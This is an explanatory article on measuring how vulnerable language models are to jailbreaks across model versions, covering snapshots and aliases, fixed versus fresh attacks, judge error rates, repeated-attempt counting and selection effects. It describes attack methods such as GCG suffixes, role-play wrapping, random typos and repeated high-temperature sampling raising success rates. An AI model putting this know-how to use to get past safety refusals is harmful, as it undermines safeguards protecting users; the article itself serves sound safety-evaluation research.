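# Measuring historical vulnerability of AI models when model versions have changed

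## Model versions, attacks and attack success rates

Developers train large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, to refuse some requests, such as those for working malware. An attack, commonly called a jailbreak, is an input designed to get the refused content anyway. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. Developers have since replaced or withdrawn many of the models those prompts targeted, so finding out whether models have become harder to attack requires comparing versions that differ in many ways at once.

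Suppose that in 2023 a researcher finds a prompt that makes GPT-3.5, then the model behind the free ChatGPT, answer questions it normally refuses. In 2026 a colleague pastes the same prompt into the current ChatGPT, gets a refusal, and concludes that models have become safer. But the refusal is evidence only about how that system responded to that prompt on that day.

Shen and colleagues ran something close to this experiment within a single year. They combined 55 of their jailbreak prompts with questions from 13 forbidden scenarios and sent them to three dated versions of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 68.5% on the March 2023 version, 67.1% on the June version and 10.3% on the November version. Without a jailbreak, however, the same kinds of question got an answer about 41% of the time on all three versions, so on the November version a plain question was roughly four times as likely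 to succeed as one with a jailbreak. That version refused even when the jailbreak prompt contained a harmless sum such as 1 + 1. Shen and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreaks. Whatever the change was, the November version seems to have reacted to the jailbreak prompt more than to the question.

### What can change under one product name

A model version is one release of a model, with its own weights (the numbers that training sets) and its own release date. A generation is a major release in a model family, such as Gemma 2 or Gemma 3 in Google's Gemma family, and it usually contains several versions. Testers rarely reach a version on its own, though. They reach a deployed system, which is the version together with

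- its system prompt, the text that the model reads before the user's first message,
- its sampling settings, which control how much chance goes into the choice of each next word,
- the filters that screen what goes in and what comes out,
- and its tools, such as web search or a code interpreter.

Any of these can change while the product keeps its name, and so can the weights.

Even a trivial change to the system prompt can lower an attack's success rate. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, changed only the date in the system prompt, which many models' templates fill in from the computer's clock. They started with 786 jailbreak prompts that had succeeded against Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, with the date set to 26 April 2026. When they reran the prompts with that date, all 786 responses were identical to the byte. With eight other dates drawn at random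 from 2024 to 2026, between 67.9% and 84.9% of the prompts still succeeded. A tester who reran the prompts on the worst of those dates would have recorded a fall of almost a third, even though the model's weights had not changed. Some of this loss is a selection effect, because a collection of prompts that worked once will include borderline ones, and any small disturbance will make some of those fail. Llama-3.1-8B, the other model tested, was steadier, at 84% to 90%.

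Commercial systems change in larger ways, as OpenAI's *Changelog* for 2026 shows. GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, does not accept custom values for temperature or top_p, the two usual controls on randomness, so a tester whose 2023 notes specify a temperature of zero cannot reproduce that setting. The same release came with monitoring that checks agent work (tasks that the model carries out over many steps) and can stop a conversation for review. An attack might therefore fail because the monitoring stopped it, even if the model itself is no more resistant than before. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a bug in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images, without changing either model's name, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. Four days later it added a hosted browser to its existing service for building agents, so a system that once read only its user's messages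 could now also read web pages.

### Snapshots, aliases and retirement

Providers offer two kinds of name for a model. A snapshot name refers to a dated version that the provider says it will not change. For example, gpt-4-0613 is GPT-4 as of 13 June 2023. An alias is a product or API name that the provider can point to a different version at any time. (The API is the interface through which programs, including most test software, send requests.) For example, gpt-4 is an alias for gpt-4-0613, and gpt-5.6 is an alias for gpt-5.6-sol.

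The model behind an alias can change. OpenAI updated chat-latest, the API name for the model that ChatGPT currently uses, on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, and there may have been unannounced changes too. OpenAI calls chat-latest a snapshot, but it behaves as an alias. In August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, gpt-3.5-turbo pointed to a snapshot from January 2024. A 2023 study that gives only that alias as its target must therefore have tested an earlier version, but the name doesn't identify which one.

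Snapshots solve this only for as long as they exist. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model and at least three for specialised variants, but it may retire a preview model with as little as two weeks' notice. The GPT-3.5 snapshots of March and June 2023 shut down on 13 September 2024. OpenAI scheduled the November snapshot's shutdown for 28 September 2026, and its list of models awaiting shutdown no longer included that snapshot by mid-November. Those snapshots include every version in Shen and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4's original snapshot, gpt-4-0314, shut down in March 2026. Newer models do not last much longer. The August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026, sixteen months after its release.

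Once a snapshot is no longer available, researchers outside the provider have only the original testers' records of how it behaved. They can't rerun a prompt with a different system prompt or sample it more times, and they can apply a new scoring method only if someone kept the original responses. Models with open weights avoid this problem because anyone can download and keep them. Zahran and colleagues could reproduce 786 old successes exactly because they had the weights and had kept the rest of the setup fixed.

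### How an attack test produces a rate

A test starts from a list of harmful goals, each a request that the model ought to refuse. The tester applies the attack to every goal, perhaps by wrapping the request in a role-play or adding a string of characters to the end. A judge, which may be a person, a simple rule or another model, then decides whether each response counts as a success. The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of goals that the attack achieves according to that judge.

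Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give each of these parts a symbol. With one attempt per goal, the rate for *n* goals comes out as

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J\big(L(\tau(P_i);\,\phi);\,P_i\big)$$

Here *P*ᵢ is a harmful goal and τ is the attack, which turns the goal into the prompt the tester sends. *L* is the target system and φ is its configuration, including the system prompt and sampling settings. *J* is the judge, which returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The judge compares the response with the original goal *P*ᵢ, so a fluent answer to a different question should score 0. If the tester makes several attempts per goal, the formula also needs a rule for combining their scores.

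As the notation shows, the ASR depends on more than the model. The goals matter a great deal. Without any jailbreak, Shen and colleagues got answers from the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 to 5.3% of their questions about illegal activity and 96.7% of those about political lobbying. The judge's standard matters too. Shen and colleagues counted a response as a success only if it answered the question, so a general description of what a botnet is did not count when the question was how to build one. Some studies check only whether the model refused. They report a non-refusal rate, the share of responses that are not refusals, whether harmful or not, which can be well above the ASR for the same responses. Judges also make mistakes, and these may differ between model versions.

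### Fixed attacks, fresh attacks and retrospective tests

Testers can repeat an attack on several model versions in two ways. A fixed attack is a set of prompts written once and sent unchanged to every version. In a fresh attack, the tester searches for new prompts against each version, using the same method and the same limit on time or queries. Suppose an automated method uses 500 queries to find a string of characters that makes a 2023 model comply. Sending that string to a 2026 model is a fixed attack, while using another 500 queries to search for a new string on the 2026 model is a fresh attack.

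A fixed prompt's success rates on an old and a new model version measure different things, because an attack also depends on the system its author developed it on. Chouldechova and colleagues call an attack direct when it targets that system and a transfer attack when it targets a different one. A fixed prompt from 2023 was a direct attack when its author tested it, and the author could keep adjusting it until it worked. The same prompt sent to a 2026 version is a transfer attack, with no chance to adjust it. We should therefore expect some drop in the success rate even if the two versions are equally easy to attack.

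A retrospective test applies attacks discovered on earlier models to a current model. Most use fixed prompts because those are easy to rerun, but a tester can also use an old method to search for new prompts. Either way, the ideas behind the attack are old, and the current model's developers may have read about them. A test with current attacks uses whatever methods attackers know at the time. A model that resists 2023 methods but does badly against 2026 ones would pass a retrospective test and still be easy to break.

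### How fast versions turn over

Model versions now replace one another faster than most research gets published. In mid-2026, the research institute Epoch AI calculated how long each leading model had held the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release on 14 March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it on 29 February 2024 and was the first of 17 models to lead the index from then up to June 2026. The median lead among those 17 was about seven weeks.

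| Model | Took the lead | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

The exact count is uncertain because Epoch AI treats any increase in the score as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error, and re-estimates old scores when it adds benchmarks. A stricter threshold would make several leads somewhat longer. The count also leaves out every version that never led. Epoch AI's data has separate entries for GPT-4o as of November 2024, January 2025 and March 2025, and OpenAI alone released ten general-purpose models through its API between 9 July and 17 November 2026, from the GPT-5.6 family to GPT-6.2.

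With a new leading model every seven weeks, a study published six months after its experiments is already three or four leading models out of date when it appears. The lead has changed at least 17 times between the model an early-2023 attack was written for and any model that leads today.

### Three claims, and what each one needs

People use retrospective tests to support three different claims: that an old attack no longer works on a given system, that a model resists attacks better than its predecessor did, and that models in general are becoming harder to attack. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish between description, inference and evaluation. Saying that one attack scored 0.65 in a test and another scored 0.40 describes what happened. Saying that the gap would hold for other goals and prompts is an inference. Saying that the gap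 makes one attack or system better is an evaluation, which needs an argument that the rate captures what "better" means.

A retrospective test with fixed prompts gives direct evidence of whether an old attack still works, but one failed attempt is weak evidence even on that question. Of the stored successes that Zahran and colleagues reran, 54.3% failed on at least one of the eight random dates, but only 2.5% failed on all eight. To claim that an attack is blocked, a tester needs repeated runs and a record of the configuration, and the claim applies only to that configuration.

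To show that a model resists attacks better than its predecessor, a tester has to try more than the prompts that people tuned on the predecessor. On the November version of GPT-3.5, 39 of the 55 prompts had success rates below 0.1. But when Shen and colleagues put random typos in 10% of the words, the best prompt's success rate rose from 0.477 to 0.857. With typos in 5% of the words, the average across all prompts rose from 0.103 to 0.388. That is still well below the March version's average of 0.685, so the November version may really have been harder to attack. However, random typos are a very crude way to search for attacks, and Shen and colleagues did not run an equal search against all three versions, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

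An old attack can also fail on a new model version for reasons unrelated to safety. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a jailbreak found on one model may not break another from a separate training run on the same data recipe. The models tested were small, with up to a billion parameters, and commercial models may behave differently. If the finding carries over, retraining alone would make some old prompts fail. Developing new attacks against each version, with the same method and budget, avoids this problem because neither version is tested only with prompts found on the other.

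The claim about models in general requires repeating that comparison across several developers and release dates, with some attacks at least as recent as the newest models. *JailMeter* (2026) makes the claim from a small sample of two model families. It reran 11 published jailbreak methods on four models from Meta's Llama series and eight from OpenAI's GPT series, and attributed the trend across release dates to advances in alignment and safety training. It also notes that attacks can succeed less often on smaller models because those models fail to follow complicated jailbreak instructions, so a low rate in its results sometimes reflects a less capable model rather than a safer one.

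## When the success rates of two versions can be compared

Suppose a test gives an ASR of 40% on an old model version and 25% on its successor. To infer that the successor is harder to attack, a tester has to treat these figures as estimates of what Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability, α. This is the chance that the attack achieves a goal drawn from the whole population of goals the tester cares about. Whether the successor is safer depends on the two values of α, and the ASRs are only evidence of those values.

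### What a success rate estimates

The value of α depends on a threat model, a precise description of the attack that the tester wants to measure. It has three parts:

- a success criterion, *s*, which settles whether any given response counts as the undesirable behaviour,
- a distribution of goals, which says which harmful requests matter and in what proportions,
- and the conditions of the attack, such as what the attacker knows about the model and how many attempts the attacker gets.

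A test only approximates the distribution of goals and *s*. Its list of goals is a sample from that distribution, often a poor one, and its judge, *J*, stands in for *s*. If the criterion is whether a response breaks the developer's policy, then *s* is the verdict of an expert who knows the policy and never makes mistakes, while *J* may be a small classifier or a search for phrases such as "I'm sorry".

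Chouldechova and colleagues give two conditions that together make a comparison of ASRs meaningful. Conceptual coherence requires that the two values of α be worth comparing, and measurement validity requires that each ASR measure its own α accurately. They draw a parallel with clinical trials. A trial that compared three-year survival on the standard treatment with two-year survival on a new one would lack conceptual coherence, however many patients it enrolled. A trial that compared three-year survival in both groups but missed more of the deaths in one of them would lack measurement validity.

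A larger sample fixes neither fault, but it does reduce sampling error, which is a separate problem. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, calculate that 75 successes on 150 prompts give a 95% confidence interval from 41.7% to 58.3%. With 150 separate prompts per version, two rates near 50% have to differ by about 11 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. Commonly used safety datasets contain only 100 to 500 harmful prompts.

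### Matching the conditions

When a tester runs the same prompt on two versions of a model, the two success rates usually estimate different quantities, because the prompt is a direct attack on one version and a transfer attack on the other. Reusing the same goals, judge and software is therefore not enough to make the comparison conceptually coherent.

Technical differences between the two tests can also change the ASR. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of characters to add to a request, against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in six setups that a competent researcher might have chosen. The setups differed in details such as the template that formats the conversation, the characters that the search could use and the numerical precision of the weights. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85% in the five setups with a system message. Removing the system message from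 one of these setups lowered the ASR from 77% to 47%. A tester who included the system message for an old version and forgot it for the new one could therefore record a 30-point improvement even if the two versions were identical.

Identical settings don't guarantee equal conditions. GCG and many similar attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase of agreement, such as "Sure, here is". Some models naturally use different words to agree, which makes such a prompt harder to find. Beyer and colleagues point out that these models appear more robust than they are. If a developer changes a model's conversational style between versions, the same attack with the same budget may succeed less often on the new version for that reason alone.

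### Counting repeated attempts

The clearest failures of conceptual coherence come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a 2023 study by Huang and colleagues, which compared GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat with the much simpler method of repeatedly sending the plain harmful request under different sampling settings. Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for the simpler method and 0.31 for GCG.

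The simple method involved sampling 392 responses to each request, eight under each of 49 settings. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge decided whether it succeeded. GCG got a single response per request. The simple method's 0.89 is therefore close to the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded, while GCG's 0.31 is the share for which its single response succeeded.

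If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

because the attacker fails only if all *K* attempts fail, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this comes to 1 − 0.99^392, or about 0.98. So a model that gives a harmful answer once in a hundred attempts has an ASR of 1% under one way of counting and 98% under the other.

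The same arithmetic can produce a false trend. Suppose each prompt has a 10% chance of success per attempt on both the old and new versions. If the original tester made ten attempts per goal and counted the goal as achieved if any attempt succeeded, the old version's ASR would be about 65%. A later tester who sends each prompt once to the new version would get about 10%, and might conclude that the developer had fixed most of the problem.

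Counting attempts in the same way for both versions removes that error, but the number of attempts counted still affects the answer. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 100 harmful prompts to the 7B and 13B chat models of Llama 2, sampling 49 responses under each of 49 settings. The single-attempt ASR stayed at around 20% under nearly all settings, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature. Higher temperatures lowered the chance of success for many prompts but raised it for others from practically zero to a small chance, which is enough when there are 49 attempts.

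Two model versions could differ in the same way. For example, version A might always comply with 20 goals out of 100 and never with the other 80, while version B complies with each goal in one attempt out of five. Both have a single-attempt ASR of 20%. After 50 attempts per goal, version A's rate is still 20% and version B's is practically 100%. Which version is more vulnerable depends on how many attempts the attacker makes, so the threat model should specify that number.

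Simply repeating a prompt can be a strong attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain harmful prompts from a benchmark by Chu and colleagues and sampled 50 responses to each from Llama 2 7B Chat at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the prompts. In the original benchmark, a single attempt with the plain prompts succeeded 31% of the time on this model. The best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about 50 attempts, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But a high ASR in an old paper may be due more to the number of attempts than to the wording of the prompts, so sending each prompt only once may produce a much lower ASR.

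Chouldechova and colleagues found that many papers define the ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code, so it is often hard to find out how a paper counted successes. The label "Top-1", for example, has two meanings. In Chu and colleagues' benchmark, it refers to goals on which at least one attempt succeeds. In the paper that introduced GPTFuzzer, an automated jailbreak generator, it is the ASR of the single most successful prompt. Both numbers tend to grow with the number of attempts or prompts, and converting one into the other requires a log of every attempt.

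### Goals that do not measure the same thing twice

Even if two tests share a threat model, their goals may represent it badly. For example, some "harmful" goals in published lists aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts in the political category of Chu and colleagues' benchmark against the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. They judged that answering only one of the prompts would clearly break the policy. Seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable. One of the acceptable prompts was a request for policy proposals that a candidate could use in a campaign. Chu and colleagues had cited success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that attacks got around OpenAI's prohibition.

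Policy changes also make versions harder to compare. OpenAI has revised its usage policy several times since that benchmark appeared. If a developer decides to allow a kind of request it used to forbid, the new version will answer more of those requests and its ASR will rise, even though nobody has found a new way past its defences. A tester who applies the old policy to both versions can still measure how often each gives content the old policy forbade, but not how well each resists attack.

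Publishing a benchmark can cause an error in the opposite direction. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains its next system version on a benchmark, which then can't be used to compare the two versions. In attack tests, the ASR would probably fall on the published goals but change less, or not at all, on goals that the developer has not seen. Beyer and colleagues observed this effect in a model trained to resist attacks, which looked more robust when they tested it on data from the same source as its training prompts.

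The mix of goals also has to stay the same. If Shen and colleagues had repeated their test of GPT-3.5 with fewer questions about political lobbying, the average success rate would have fallen even though the model hadn't changed.

### How judge errors distort the comparison

Two rates describe how well a judge identifies attacks that succeed according to the criterion *s*. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of these successes that the judge recognises. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

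A judge can report a success in two ways. Either the attack succeeded, with probability α, and the judge recognised it, with probability TPR. Or the attack failed, with probability 1 − α, and the judge made a mistake, with probability FPR. Adding the two gives the ASR that a tester should expect with one attempt per goal:

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ASR}) = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

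Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show how two equally vulnerable systems can appear different. In their example, α is 0.5 for both systems and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly, yet the expected ASRs are 0.46 and 0.60. The following error rates produce these figures.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success probability (α) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
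| True positive rate | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| False positive rate | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Expected ASR | 0.46 | 0.60 |

The judge misses many real successes on system A and raises many false alarms on system B. It makes the same number of mistakes on both, so readers couldn't detect the problem from a paper that reported only the judge's accuracy. If A were the newer version, the test would show a 14-point improvement that hadn't happened.

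Rearranging the equation gives a correction:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.50, and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.50. The correction works only if the judge's error rates are measured separately for each system. A tester who used the rates from system A for system B would get (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 0.73, for system B, which would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23.

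Suppose instead that the judge's error rates are the same on both versions. The difference between the two expected ASRs is then (TPR − FPR) times the difference between the two values of α. With any imperfect judge that does better than chance, the comparison gets the direction of the change right but understates its size. For example, with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, if α falls from 20% on the old version to 2% on the new one, the expected ASR falls from 22% to 6.7%. The true success rate has fallen tenfold, but the measured rate falls only about threefold, and almost three quarters of the successes counted on the new version are false alarms.

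Repeated attempts make false alarms a bigger problem, because the judge can err on each one. Beyer and colleagues warn that this inflates the results of attacks that make many attempts. If the judge's errors were independent, an FPR of 1% and 50 attempts per goal would give a model that never produced a harmful answer an ASR of about 40%.

There is good evidence that judges' error rates vary between models. Beyer and colleagues compared two widely used judges, one from the HarmBench benchmark and one from StrongREJECT, on 5.27 million responses. They found biases of up to 24% for particular models and up to 25% for particular attacks. The models in their main comparison all derived from Mistral 7B, so a judge's bias can differ even between closely related models. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example from Andriushchenko and colleagues in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking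 of two models from one developer. A rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a language-model judge gave 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

Differences in style may be part of the cause. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 language models as safety judges and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences about which source was safer by up to 98%. Larger judges weren't consistently less affected. Panels of several judges did better, though even the best still reacted to such wording. Two versions of a model can easily differ in how much they apologise or how long their answers are. A judge that responds to these features may report a change in vulnerability when only the style of the answers has changed.

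Beyer and colleagues recommend checking the judge by hand on each new attack or defence, for example by reading 100 responses. A new model version needs the same check, but 100 responses are too few if the version is resistant. If α is 2%, a random sample of 100 will include about two real successes, which is not enough to estimate the TPR. The FPR is uncertain as well, since five false alarms in 100 failed attacks are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 11%. With that range, the correction for the 6.7% ASR above gives estimates of α from about 6% to below zero. For recent models with low success rates, the judge's errors can therefore be larger than the success rate the tester wants to measure.

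### How far judges disagree

*JailMeter* illustrates how much the choice of judge can matter. It sent 660 attack prompts to GPT-4o mini, removed the responses that contained refusal phrases, and labelled 330 of the rest by hand. Of these, 73 (22%) were successes, meaning that they showed an understanding of the request and answered it completely and clearly.

*JailMeter* then tested eight published judging methods, along with its own, on the same responses. Three of the eight come from the benchmarks HarmBench, StrongREJECT and JailbreakRadar (the published version of Chu and colleagues' work). The other five come from papers about particular attacks, including ADC, CodeAttack, PastTense and I-FSJ. The last column of the table is calculated from the precision and recall that *JailMeter* reports for each method.

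| Judging method | Labelled successes it recognised | Responses it counted as successes |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakRadar | 99% | 92% |
| PastTense | 75% | 42% |
| ADC | 85% | 35% |
| CodeAttack | 73% | 35% |
| HarmBench | 81% | 34% |
| JailMeter | 95% | 22% |
| StrongREJECT | 26% | 8% |
| I-FSJ | 0% | 0% |

A tester who scored an old version with JailbreakRadar's method and a new one with StrongREJECT's could see the ASR fall from 92% to 8% even if both versions gave the same responses. According to *JailMeter*, JailbreakRadar's method tends to count any cooperative reply as a success, even if it lacks what the request asked for. StrongREJECT's method scores how specific and convincing the answer is, and in this test it rejected most answers that humans had labeled successful.

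The fifth method from an attack paper, which Shen and colleagues used in their study of GPT-3.5, recognised none of the 73 successes. *JailMeter* ran it with GPT-4o mini as the judging model and on a hard set of responses, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method worked on GPT-3.5 in 2023. It is still a reason to be careful when comparing Shen and colleagues' rates with those of a later study.

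This comparison probably exaggerates how much judges usually disagree, because the test set leaves out clear refusals, which are the easiest responses to judge. *JailMeter* is also the source of both the test set and the criterion, which helps to explain why its own method came first, with 97% accuracy. Some of the other judges apply different criteria. CodeAttack's judge, for instance, scores whether a response violates OpenAI's policy, and an incomplete response can do that. The spread therefore comes partly from disagreement about what counts as a success, which is a problem of conceptual coherence, and only partly from judge error. Every response came from GPT-4o mini, so the table doesn't show the judges' error rates for any other model version.

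### When the judge changes version

Keeping the same judge doesn't help if the judge changes. An early example comes from research on toxic language, where many studies relied on the Perspective API, an online service that scores how rude or disrespectful a text is. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored a well-known collection of prompts whose published scores dated from before September 2020. The texts were identical, but the number that the service rated as toxic had dropped from 21,744 to 11,676 by February 2023.

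The change also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a benchmark that adds new models as they appear, had scored each model's outputs when the model joined. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the outputs of all 37 models in April 2023, about six months after HELM launched, 13 results changed on the main measure. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic. Since newer versions of the service mostly gave lower scores, a model could look less toxic than another simply because it joined later. Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that would explain such large shifts. They recommended rescoring old outputs before any comparison, and treating results as not safely comparable when the outputs are unavailable.

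Most attack studies now use language models as judges, and providers update and retire these models too. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025), a paper on judging the relevance of search results, notes that this can make it impossible to repeat an evaluation with the original judge. Testers may then switch to a newer judge, assuming it is at least as good.

Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on that belief. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) compared successive releases of the MiniMax M2 series as judges, mostly on choosing the better of two answers. None of their nine comparisons between neighbouring releases showed a reliable gain in accuracy. When they swapped the order of the answers in one test, even the latest release, M2.7, changed 14.7% of its verdicts. Asking the same judge several times and taking a majority vote hardly helped, because a judge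 that gets an answer wrong once usually gets it wrong again.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three open-weight judges score the same research proposals. Each replacement changed the scores in a different way:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 overall, by about a third of a standard deviation.
- Gemma 4 was harsher than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more generous to strong ones, so the average barely moved while many proposals changed places.
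- Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it still wrote specific comments on each of them.

They also tested two commercial pairs, in which GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek's pro model was more lenient than its flash model. A newer judge may therefore be stricter or more lenient, and its release date does not indicate which.

If judges of harmful content behave similarly, the Qwen kind of change would raise or lower every version's ASR, and a tester could largely correct for it by comparing the two judges on the same responses. The Gemma kind is more serious because it could raise one version's ASR and lower another's, and no single adjustment would correct both. A judge that failed as Mistral-Small 3.2 did would be useless for telling versions apart. Both studies tested other tasks, so it is unknown how often these problems occur with jailbreak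 judges. The effect also depends on the task, since Mistral-Small 3.2 could still tell good from bad when it scored computer code.

One way to detect such changes is to keep a set of anchors, which are fixed responses with trusted labels, and have the current judge rescore them periodically. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 judge calls before a new judge goes into use. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses human-labeled anchors to work out whether a falling score comes from the tested system or its judge. Because the anchors are fixed, the judge must have changed if its scores on them move away from the human labels. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge partway through a stream of evaluations, the method detected a change of judge in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the tested system. When Li instead gave the judge a stricter scoring prompt, the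 method identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. These tests used ratings of helpfulness and of summaries, but the same logic applies to other subjects.

In retrospective tests, anchors show whether a judge still scores old responses as it used to, but they don't include responses from models newer than the anchor set. A judge could score every anchor as before and still score a new version's responses wrongly if, for example, they apologise at length and then answer the question. People have to label a sample of the new version's responses to find such errors.

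## How the dates of the attack, the model and the test are confounded

Even a perfect judge can't correct for the way people choose old attacks. Suppose a researcher writes 100 prompts that each work 20% of the time on the old version of a model and 20% on the new one. The researcher tries each prompt once on the old version and keeps the 20 or so that succeed. When a colleague later runs those 20 on the new version, about four work. The success rate appears to have fallen from 100% to 20%, although the two versions are equally easy to attack. Running the same 20 prompts again on the old version would also have produced about four successes.

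### Attacks chosen because they once worked

Statisticians call this effect regression to the mean. Its size depends on how much the prompts differ in reliability. A prompt's chance of being kept is proportional to its chance *p* of working, so the kept prompts succeed on a second run at an average rate of

$$\frac{E[p^2]}{E[p]} = \bar p + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p}$$

where *p̄* is the average of *p* over all 100 prompts. If every prompt works 20% of the time, the variance is zero and the rate is 20%. If half of them work 5% of the time and the other half 35%, the average is still 20%, but the kept prompts succeed about 31% of the time on a second run. No standard correction exists, then, and the tester has to rerun the kept prompts on the old version to find the right baseline. If the provider has retired that version, the original log can do the same job, provided that it includes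 the failures. The tester sends all 100 prompts to the new version and compares the result with the original 20 out of 100. People who post jailbreaks on forums have little reason to include the ones that failed, so this is rarely possible with prompts collected there.

Rerunning the prompts on the old version doesn't catch every kind of selection. Suppose each prompt either always works or never works on a given version, 20 of the 100 work on each version, and the two sets of 20 are unrelated. The 20 prompts kept from the old version will work on it every time, but only about four of them will work on the new one. This difference arises because the researcher kept the prompts that happened to fit the old version, and the new version is again no harder to attack. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* suggests that this can happen even between two training runs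 on the same data recipe.

A tester can detect this by also finding prompts that work on the new version and trying them on the old one. If those mostly fail too, a poor fit between prompt and version explains at least part of the original fall in success rate. Mitra (2026), in *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, calls the two directions forward and backward transfer and found low transfer rates in both.

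Selection can also preserve a judge's mistakes, because an automated method that rewrites a prompt until the judge accepts the response will sometimes stop at one the judge was wrong to accept. *JailMeter* found that some methods scored far below the results in their original papers, and points out that rewriting can move a prompt away from the original request, so that the model cooperates but answers a different question. If a later tester uses a stricter judge, these false successes disappear, and the lower success rate can look like an improvement in the model.

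### Reading a table of attacks and models

Even without selection, the apparent trend depends on which attacks a tester runs on which models. The table below gives invented success rates for attacks and models from three years.

| | 2023 model | 2024 model | 2025 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 attacks | 60% | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 attacks | 65% | 60% | 25% |
| 2025 attacks | 70% | 65% | 60% |

The first row comes from a retrospective test with 2023 attacks and falls from 60% to 5%. It shows whether old attacks still work, which matters if the main worry is people copying jailbreaks from old forum posts. The diagonal pairs each model with attacks from its own year. It stays at 60%, so attackers in 2025 did as well against the models of their day as attackers in 2023 did. The last row falls from 70% to 60% and shows which model would best resist the methods of 2025, which a company needs to know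 when deciding whether to replace a 2023 model with a newer one.

Only 5% of the 2023 attacks succeed against the 2025 model, but 60% of the 2025 attacks do, so testing it with old attacks would miss most of its vulnerability. Against the 2023 model, the success rate rises from 60% with the 2023 attacks to 70% with the 2025 attacks, even though the model has not changed, because attackers have found better methods. Anyone still running an old open-weight model faces this increased risk.

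A flat diagonal made up of published attacks is weak evidence that nothing has changed. A researcher whose method works 5% of the time on current models will probably keep improving it rather than publish it, so published attacks will tend to have high success rates on the models of their day, however hard those models are to attack.

The table also leaves out the date of the test. That date is the same throughout if one team runs all nine combinations in the same week. But rates from papers published in different years have different test dates, and often different judges and numbers of attempts. Hosted models may also have changed between those dates.

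*JailMeter* contains a real table of this kind, with attacks ordered by publication date and models by release date. The paper attributes the lower success rates on newer models to better safety training, but where an attack is older than the models, its success rate would also fall if attacks became less effective with age.

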